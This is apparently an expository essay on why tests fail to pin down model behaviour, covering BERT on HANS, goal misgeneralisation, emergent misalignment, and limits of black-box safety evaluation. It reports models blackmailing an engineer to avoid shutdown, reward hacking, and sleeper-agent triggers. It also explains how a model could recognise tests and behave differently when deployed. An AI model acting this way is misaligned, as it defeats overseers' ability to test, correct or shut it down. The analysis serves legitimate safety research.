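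McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen checked how well this rule works on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs used for training. It gives the right answer for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get those pairs right by adding a rule about negation, while still ignoring word order.

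They then generated a diagnostic set called HANS, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 30 patterns. In half of the patterns, the word-overlap rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. Four networks of different designs scored well on MNLI but mostly got less than 10% on these patterns, where guessing would get 50%. One of the four was BERT, a Google language model that was among the best at this task at the time. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

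The test covered only one copy of BERT, so it does not establish that BERT, trained in this way, cannot tell who called whom. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier added to BERT and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
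|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All HANS pairs on which only the broad word-overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Of these: a phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Of these: passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

With 1,000 pairs per pattern, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for each copy's score, so chance in the choice of sentences cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%. On MNLI, the copies had similar scores and also gave similar answers to individual pairs. Two copies agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong.

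Retraining alone would be misleading for the passive sentences, because all 100 copies failed on them and the failure therefore looks structural. A network that handled passives correctly would not score any lower on MNLI, where the correct labels also follow the meaning of the sentences. Training just happened to produce the same shortcut every time. Other evidence also suggests that BERT could have learned a better rule. The earlier study found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, and Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) likewise suspected a shortage of informative training examples more than a limitation of BERT itself.

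Copies of a network can score differently without following different rules, especially on a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a different task with sentence pairs. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain on an unlimited test set. Choosing the runs with the best validation scores therefore gained almost nothing on the test. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points and the estimate was 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the runs.

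Later work found that the 100 copies' weights differed in a way that matched the difference in their behavior. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of copies, one that used sentence structure and one that treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that these groups lie in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them. If a researcher gradually blends the weights of two copies from the same group, the error stays low, but it rises if the copies come from different groups. Someone with access to the weights could therefore detect a difference between the groups, even though the copies' MNLI scores were almost the same.

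D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and varied the base model too. They trained five from scratch on the same general text, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while results on HANS and 11 other stress tests varied much more. Some of that variation came from the base model's seed. Models that different developers fine-tune from the same published base model may therefore share some of its arbitrary tendencies.

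The researchers also tested the networks for gender stereotypes. For each profession, a network rated how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The researchers then calculated how strongly the difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks, while the networks' agreement with human ratings on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. Performance on the ordinary test had little connection with the strength of the stereotype, so a developer could in principle have had an accurate network without a strong stereotype.

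### Current models on real work

These experiments used networks from 2020 or earlier, which are far weaker than today's language models. Current systems that tie on benchmarks can still differ elsewhere. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports how six models did on tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

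The copies of BERT are evidence that one training procedure can produce two networks with equal scores and different behaviour. The difference between these two systems does not show this, because different companies trained them separately.

Two systems can also have similar overall scores on an index but different scores on its individual benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores for the preceding versions of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable. Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable's 167. Two systems with such different strengths can easily perform differently on a new mix of tasks.

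The size of the gap is also uncertain. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October those preceding versions both averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, so at that point their near-equal index scores went with equal results at work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts 11 tasks in the October round, and in a test that small a few tasks can move the average a long way. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poorly at software engineering.

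### Whether more stress tests would be enough

More stress tests rule out candidate rules. In the two-input example, a single test item determines both weights. The right answer for the input (1, 0) is 1, so w1 must be 1, and since the weights add up to 1, w2 must be 0. Testing on HANS similarly showed which copies of BERT relied most on word overlap.

But each stress test shows how a network behaves on only one more distribution. If the two-input network had a third input that was 0 in every test so far, the weight on that input could still have any value. Similarly, across the 100 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained, the correlation between the HANS score and the scores on other stress tests, such as those for misspelling, negation and numerical reasoning, was never above about 0.2. Choosing the network with the best HANS score would therefore have done little to improve the scores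 on the other tests.

Selecting a network in this way also takes many more training runs as the number of requirements grows. Suppose a developer has ten requirements, and each run has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. On average, only one run in 1,024 would meet all ten, so a developer with 100 copies would probably have none that did.

Changing the training is often more practical than choosing among finished networks. Min and colleagues generated new training examples by rearranging sentences from MNLI, so that word order would matter more often. If the training procedure is underspecified, such a change need not lower the ordinary score, because some networks can meet the extra requirement and still score as well as the others. However, once the training data includes sentences of this kind, they are part of the training distribution, so a good score on new ones is an ordinary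 held-out result and does not show how the network handles other kinds of sentence.

Someone also has to think of each test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, note that people often find shortcuts by chance or intuition. For instance, some networks for sentence inference could predict the right label after reading only one of the two sentences. The researchers who found this had to try leaving a sentence out, since a test of word order would not have been designed to reveal it.

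D'Amour and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that any fixed list of tests would be enough. They analysed a simplified network with random, fixed weights in its first layer and trained weights in its second, in the limit where the network and its data become very large. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on the original distribution, but for either one, some small change to the inputs roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. This change depends on the random weights, so a test designed around one network's weakness could miss the other's. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the change deliberately, but ordinary use may never produce it.

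For some uses, a few stress tests are enough. A hospital about to buy one new type of camera can test the network on images from that camera, and may not need to know which rule the network follows. Testing is harder for a general-purpose language model, because its developer cannot list in advance the kinds of requests users will send.

Comparing the answers of several copies of a network can help find inputs on which the tests don't determine its behavior, even when nobody knows the right answers. The ResNet-50 copies disagreed about three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and a developer could treat such disagreement as a warning. Agreement is less informative. On the passive sentences in HANS, all 100 copies of BERT gave nearly the same answers, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

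## Goals and trained conduct that hold only in familiar settings

The networks in the experiments so far gave one label or answer at a time. An agent takes many actions in a row, such as moves in a game, and it can fail on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. It can lose its skill and get stuck or run into obstacles. It can also keep its skill but pursue a goal that matched the one its developers intended only during training. This second failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

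Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. If another quantity always rises with the reward during training, an agent that maximises that quantity gets as much reward as one that does what the developers intended.

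The word "goal" need not imply that the agent wants anything. Langosco and colleagues calculated whether an agent's path across a grid was better explained by a goal of reaching a particular square or by a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They tested this on paths they had generated to illustrate two kinds of failure. When the target had moved but the path still led to its old position, the goal explanation was more than 99.9% probable. When the starting point had changed and the path mostly wandered at random, it was about 7% probable. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so in their game experiments the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

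### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known of these experiments is old, and its network was tiny by current standards. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reached it competently. The agent would also have scored well in a held-out test on new levels from the same generator, because the coin would have been at the right-hand end there too.

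The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

It is easy to misjudge how often this happened, because an agent that runs through a level touches some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. The gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance with this many levels, but the trained agent's skill at avoiding enemies and pits can explain it, so the result is not evidence of partial success. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

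"Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the agent's behavior in the training levels. To test which fit better, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" was the better description. The network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Anyone predicting the agent's behavior from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

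Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and more variation helped further. A second study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels and reported that the agent could then find coins anywhere in the level.

Variation helped less in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find cheese. The agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at different spots in a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

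In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test changed only this ratio, to twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

### Why ordinary training allows the wrong goal

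In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a result that explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose each level gives a total reward between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal and the intended goal require different behaviour in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still do as well as possible on the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best achievable.

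If α, the share of levels on which the goals differ, is 0.1%, the agent loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training stops near the best average, and it may produce this agent if it stops within 0.001 of that average. A held-out test of 1,000 levels would contain about one level on which the goals differ. In a setting where they differ on every level and the agent loses 0.5 each time by pursuing the wrong goal, its average would be 0.5 below the best.

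The theorem shows that such an agent can pass training, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. In CoinRun, 2% of levels was evidently enough to change what the agent learned. The outcome also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and the theorem doesn't account for that.

The paper's remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignored the cheese would then face more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralisation within the range of levels the developer can generate, as long as the reward is correct on unusual levels too. In experiments on small grid worlds, current versions of the method did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

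### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on coding requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the fine-tuned models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct contrary to what a model's developers intend.

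An in-distribution test would have contained only coding requests, so it would have measured how often the model wrote insecure code but not what medical advice it gave.

A test made up only of general questions would have been misleading in a different way. After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of such questions, but to 65% when the prompts also contained reminders of coding. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions, so an average over a few questions depends heavily on which ones the tester picked.

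Diluting the bad data can make a standard test miss the effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked it general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", either plainly or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
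|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers suggest that a model can fit the bad examples by changing its conduct either everywhere or only in contexts that resemble those examples. In their explanation, training on ordinary conversations penalizes the first change, because the model would get those conversations wrong, but hardly penalizes the second.

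A negative result on standard questions may also fail to hold when the questions resemble the training data. The 2025 study included a control in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this data answered the standard questions normally, which suggested that the stated purpose had prevented the harm. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and worded the questions as if for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, only 0.3% were, so the control result held up much better for that model.

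Ordinary training can still remove most of the problem. After GPT-4o was trained on the insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, its rate with the Python format fell to only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times its rate on the plain questions.

### Good conduct in chat and misconduct on tasks

In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose the bad examples. Misalignment can also arise from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't do what was asked. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that models which learned to reward hack in a realistic training setup also became misaligned in other ways.

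They then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tests, where a model carries out a task with tools. At 70%, for example, a model that had misbehaved in 30% of runs before the safety training would still misbehave in 21% afterwards. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked completely.

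Giving a model tools can change its behavior even when the prompt stays the same. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares identical prompts with and without tools, and reports that violation rates rose from 0% without tools to as high as 85% with them. A model without tools cannot carry out a forbidden action, so some of this increase results from the comparison itself. But the model also refused the requests in the text-only setting, and those refusals did not predict what it would do with tools.

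### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic found the same gap in its own models. It tested them in fictional scenarios where a model acts as an agent and has an unethical way to achieve its goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

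Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting the behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose initial training took place before the scenarios were published. They measured its average rate of misconduct across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers tried the obvious fix, which was to train on similar scenarios. They generated thousands of them and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model could have misbehaved but did not. They also made a version of this dataset in which the responses discussed the ethics of the situation. To get these responses, they gave the model extra instructions about values, which they removed before training.

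In a third, quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. The model has no tools and no incentive of its own to misbehave. The table gives each dataset's size in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

| Added training | Approximate size | Rate of misconduct |
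|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists and discusses the ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered. Each answer went through a final rewrite to bring it closer to the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

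The last two models performed almost equally on this test. The researchers also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on the similar scenarios did not improve results on the audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the audit because the two models differ in many other ways.

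A rate of 1% therefore means different things for the two experimental models. It could come from a general change in conduct or from a change limited to scenarios like those in training. For the model trained on scenarios similar to the test's, the result hardly distinguishes these explanations, because it depends on how closely the test resembles the training data as well as on how well the model behaves.

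A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a developer thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and that a model with a general change would pass the test 95% of the time. If the test closely resembles the training data, a model with a narrow change would also pass 95% of the time, and a pass leaves the odds even. If the test is very different, a model with a narrow change might pass only 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of a general change to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%. To interpret a score, an outside tester therefore needs to know what the developer trained on. (A model may also pass because it recognises the test, which is a separate problem.)

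### Whether well-chosen training carries over

One reply is that these failures come from poor training, and that good training does carry over to new settings. The advice experiment supports this. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

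The team also added tool descriptions to existing chat training data. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were not useful for answering them. This led to a small but significant improvement on the agentic scenarios. As with the coins in CoinRun, it helped to vary a feature during training that would later change.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that good conduct could spread even more widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they mixed a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary training. On 44 of 53 evaluations of matters such as deception and reward hacking, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without this data. When the extra data came only from conversations about health, the model still improved on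 tests in other fields. This broad benefit from narrow training on good conduct is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

Other well-meant training has carried over poorly to new settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three models that were trained differently between their initial training and their training in reasoning. One was trained on about 230,000 synthetic documents in which AIs choose the right action, another on documents in which AIs choose the wrong action, and the third on neither. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The models trained on the two sets of documents scored similarly on most chat tests, and the three models' average scores on agentic tests did not differ significantly.

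Anthropic and OpenAI both trained models on text about well-behaved AIs, but only one of them saw a clear benefit on scenarios with tools. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the documents were different and the OpenAI models had no other safety training. Nobody has established which of the differences explains the results.

Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining the reasons for good conduct is a large part of what makes it carry over to new settings. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a simple version of this idea. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure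 rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. This suggests that a dataset containing reasons may work partly because of something other than the reasons, though it doesn't refute the larger claim, since a stated rule is much simpler than ethical reasoning.

Good conduct can carry over to new settings, sometimes very different ones, but developers cannot yet predict when it will. They find out by testing the model on inputs unlike its training data. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in these scenarios, but says its auditing still cannot rule out catastrophic actions in others.

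Good conduct can also fade with further training. De la Fuente and Conmy took two published versions of a model that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misconduct, and trained them further on ordinary, unrelated examples. At its worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement in its conduct. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the intended principles, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Meanwhile, both versions' scores on a set of hard science questions rose, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would have seen an improvement. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps changing after release, its test results apply to an earlier version, so a developer would have to repeat the conduct tests after each round of training.

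## What testing can and cannot rule out about rare inputs

A network that fails on one input in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 inputs without a failure. A model with millions of users will receive inputs that rare many times a day, so its developer needs to know what a test with no failures can rule out.

### When no test fails

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests with no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit for the same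 test, 1.2%, because it doesn't take into account that there were no failures.

Even the tighter limit allows many failures in wide use.

| Tests without a failure | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one expected failure, the tester needs about three times as many tests as there will be uses. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. The limit applies only to uses with the same input distribution as the tests.

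Some failures depend on a trigger, a feature of an input that switches a network to different behavior. If a trigger appears in one input in 100,000, a tester must draw about 300,000 inputs at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Language models add another difficulty, because their replies to the same request can vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five small open models with safety training. The researchers gave the models 313 harmful requests. They first generated one reply per request by always choosing the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random replies to each. A separate model judged which replies were harmful.

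| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests through these errors alone. Still, the models differ a great deal under the same judge, including two that tied on single replies.

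### Two systems that pass every test

Two thought experiments show how little a perfect score implies without further assumptions. In one, a look-up table contains only the right answers to a test's questions, so it gets full marks but cannot answer any other question. In the other, a model recognises test inputs and sends them to a well-behaved sub-model. It handles all other inputs itself and behaves badly on them.

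Nobody thinks current models work in either way. But a tester who relies on a score needs some other reason to exclude both systems, because both would get that score.

A network with billions of weights could easily store 10,000 answers, so its size does not rule out the look-up table. A held-out test rules it out, because a table fixed in advance would have no entry for most of the questions. But this assumes that the questions were kept out of training, which the tester has to learn from records or the developer because the network's answers cannot show it.

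A tester could exclude the sub-model by assuming that nothing distinguishes test inputs from real ones. This assumption holds if the test consists of randomly chosen real inputs, collected from users and presented in the same way. It is harder to satisfy for dangerous situations, which testers usually have to invent. Testers can train a classifier to tell their invented inputs from real ones. If the classifier fails, that is some evidence that the two are alike, but the model may still detect differences that the classifier missed.

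Alternatively, the tester could assume that ordinary training does not produce such a system. This is reasonable, since a test recogniser with a separate sub-model is complicated and most training gives no obvious reason to build one. But experience with earlier models supports this assumption about training only partly, because people observed those models on a limited range of inputs too. A milder version of the problem can also occur without a sub-model. Kutasov and colleagues' training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test improved behaviour on that test but not on the wider audit.

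Tests of a model's outputs are particularly unreliable for showing that it lacks an ability. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell ravens from crows. A model that can't must give both birds the same label, which the tester will notice after showing it both. But a model that can tell them apart may also label both "crow", and its outputs are then the same as the weaker model's. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves more generally that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction but cannot show that it doesn't, unless the model cooperates. The proof assumes that the stronger model can work out and produce exactly the replies the weaker one would give; a test might detect an imperfect imitation.

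### How far off a clean test can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much a hidden trigger can distort an estimate of risk. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in deployment (real use). L is the difference in the network's average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. The tester has to estimate the average loss in deployment without knowing whether the network is safe or is an unsafe one whose outputs differ only when the trigger is present.

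The tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. If none contains the trigger, the safe and unsafe networks produce identical results. The probability of drawing no input with the trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.

In deployment, the two networks' average losses differ by at least δL. Consider the midpoint between them. If the tester's estimate falls on the wrong side of it, the estimate is off by at least δL/2. When the test results are identical, the estimate is the same for both networks, so it must be on the wrong side for one of them. If a coin toss decided which network the tester received, the estimate would then be on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying these together gives

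expected error ≥ (δL/2) × (1/2) × (1 − ε)ᵐ = (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two networks, so for at least one of them the expected error is at least this large, whatever method the tester uses. (The argument ignores the error of estimates that fall on the right side. Counting that as well would double the bound.)

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 test inputs but 1 of every 10 deployment inputs, and the unsafe network fails only on inputs with the trigger, and on all of them. It then fails on 10% of deployment inputs, while the safe network fails on none.

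| Random tests (m) | Chance that no test contains the trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 0.0001 percentage points |

The bound is large here because the trigger is 10,000 times as common in deployment as in testing. If it were equally rare in both, the bound for 10,000 tests would be only about 2 in a million.

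Testers can choose each query based on earlier answers instead of sampling at random. For such testers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε). The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of containing it, however the tester chooses. This also makes the trigger about as rare in deployment as in testing, which is why ε replaces δ. With the numbers above and 10,000 queries, the bound is again about 2 in a million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a tester who chooses queries well could do far better than one who samples at random. To get a large gap against testers who choose their queries, Srivastava has to assume that whoever supplies the inputs in deployment has information that the tester lacks.

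These worst-case results show what would follow if a network had a hidden trigger. Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained networks have one. The results also assume that the unsafe network's outputs match the safe one's exactly whenever the trigger is absent, but a real network's outputs might differ slightly even then. One of the paper's example triggers is snow, which the developer of a driving network would probably think to test, and 200 snow scenes are enough to reveal a serious problem.

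### Whether the comparison with internal methods is fair

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for testers who can look inside the network. These testers use a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's internal activations, in this case whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged, minus 1. A probe that is right on 90% of each has γ = 0.8.

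According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the deployment risk to within r, except with probability η, by using

(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from testing. For a margin of one percentage point, 95% confidence and γ = 0.8, that is about 1.5 million of each. The formula does not contain ε, so it appears that a probe makes the rarity of the trigger irrelevant.

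However, the theorem lets the tester who has a probe use samples from deployment, which the testers limited to outputs did not have. With such samples and the right answers, those testers could measure the failure rate directly. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of one percentage point with about 18,400 samples, far fewer than 1.5 million. Much of the probe's apparent advantage therefore comes from the deployment samples. A probe could still be useful when right answers are hard to get, because it can flag an input without them.

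The theorem also assumes that the tester knows how accurate the probe is. Measuring how often the probe detects the trigger requires inputs that contain the trigger, and a tester who has those inputs can run the network on them and look at its outputs.

The stated number of samples also seems too small. The proof estimates the loss on trigger inputs as if the full test sample could be used for this. If the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs, a sample of 1.5 million contains about 15 trigger inputs, while a probe with 90% accuracy wrongly flags about 150,000 others. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that internal methods overcome the problem. Experiments with probes on networks with known triggers are more informative.

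### Models that no test of a given kind can separate

In Srivastava's setting, a large enough random test will include the trigger. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a case in which no test ever includes it. Its theorem assumes that two possible models behave identically in every interaction a test can produce, but differently in some others. The test results then have the same probabilities for both models, so no amount of such testing can identify which one the tester has. A latent property, such as a model's aim, is called non-identifiable when the available evidence fits several possibilities equally well.

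The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the result matters only to the extent that real tests fail to rule out such pairs of models. Santos-Grueiro gives a simulated example in which agents cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround a bridge in the test layouts but are missing half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent completed 100,000 runs in both settings.

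| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The agent that takes shortcuts must have failed in nearly every layout without guardrails. Another 100,000 runs with guardrails would not have revealed this, but a few runs without them would have. The theorem limits what a fixed range of tests can show, but a tester can always widen that range.

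Santos-Grueiro also derives a result that helps testers, which is that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment only as far as the information it receives differs. Suppose that testing and deployment are equally common, and that even an ideal observer of the model's inputs could guess which was which only 55% of the time. Then the rate of any particular behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two. A dangerous behaviour that never occurs in testing could still occur in up to 10% of deployment cases. To guarantee a difference of no more than 3 in 10,000, the tests would have to be so realistic that the observer guessed correctly at most 50.015% of the time, barely better than chance.

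Whether models recognise tests is an empirical question, but language models can clearly contain triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave differently when a trigger was present, and the models still did so after standard safety training.

A switch of this kind can also fail when its trigger is reworded. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one harmless label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated deployment. It was right every time with the wording used in training. With paraphrased instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of them. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd.

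The researchers in these experiments planted the triggers deliberately. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to an accidental trigger when they fine-tuned models partly on insecure code, because nobody chose the Python format to trigger misconduct. None of these results show how often ordinary training produces triggers that nobody has thought to look for.

### Forecasting failures from tests that found none

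The 3/n rule uses only the fact that no test failed. A tester can learn more by also measuring how close each input came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look safe on a single try, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

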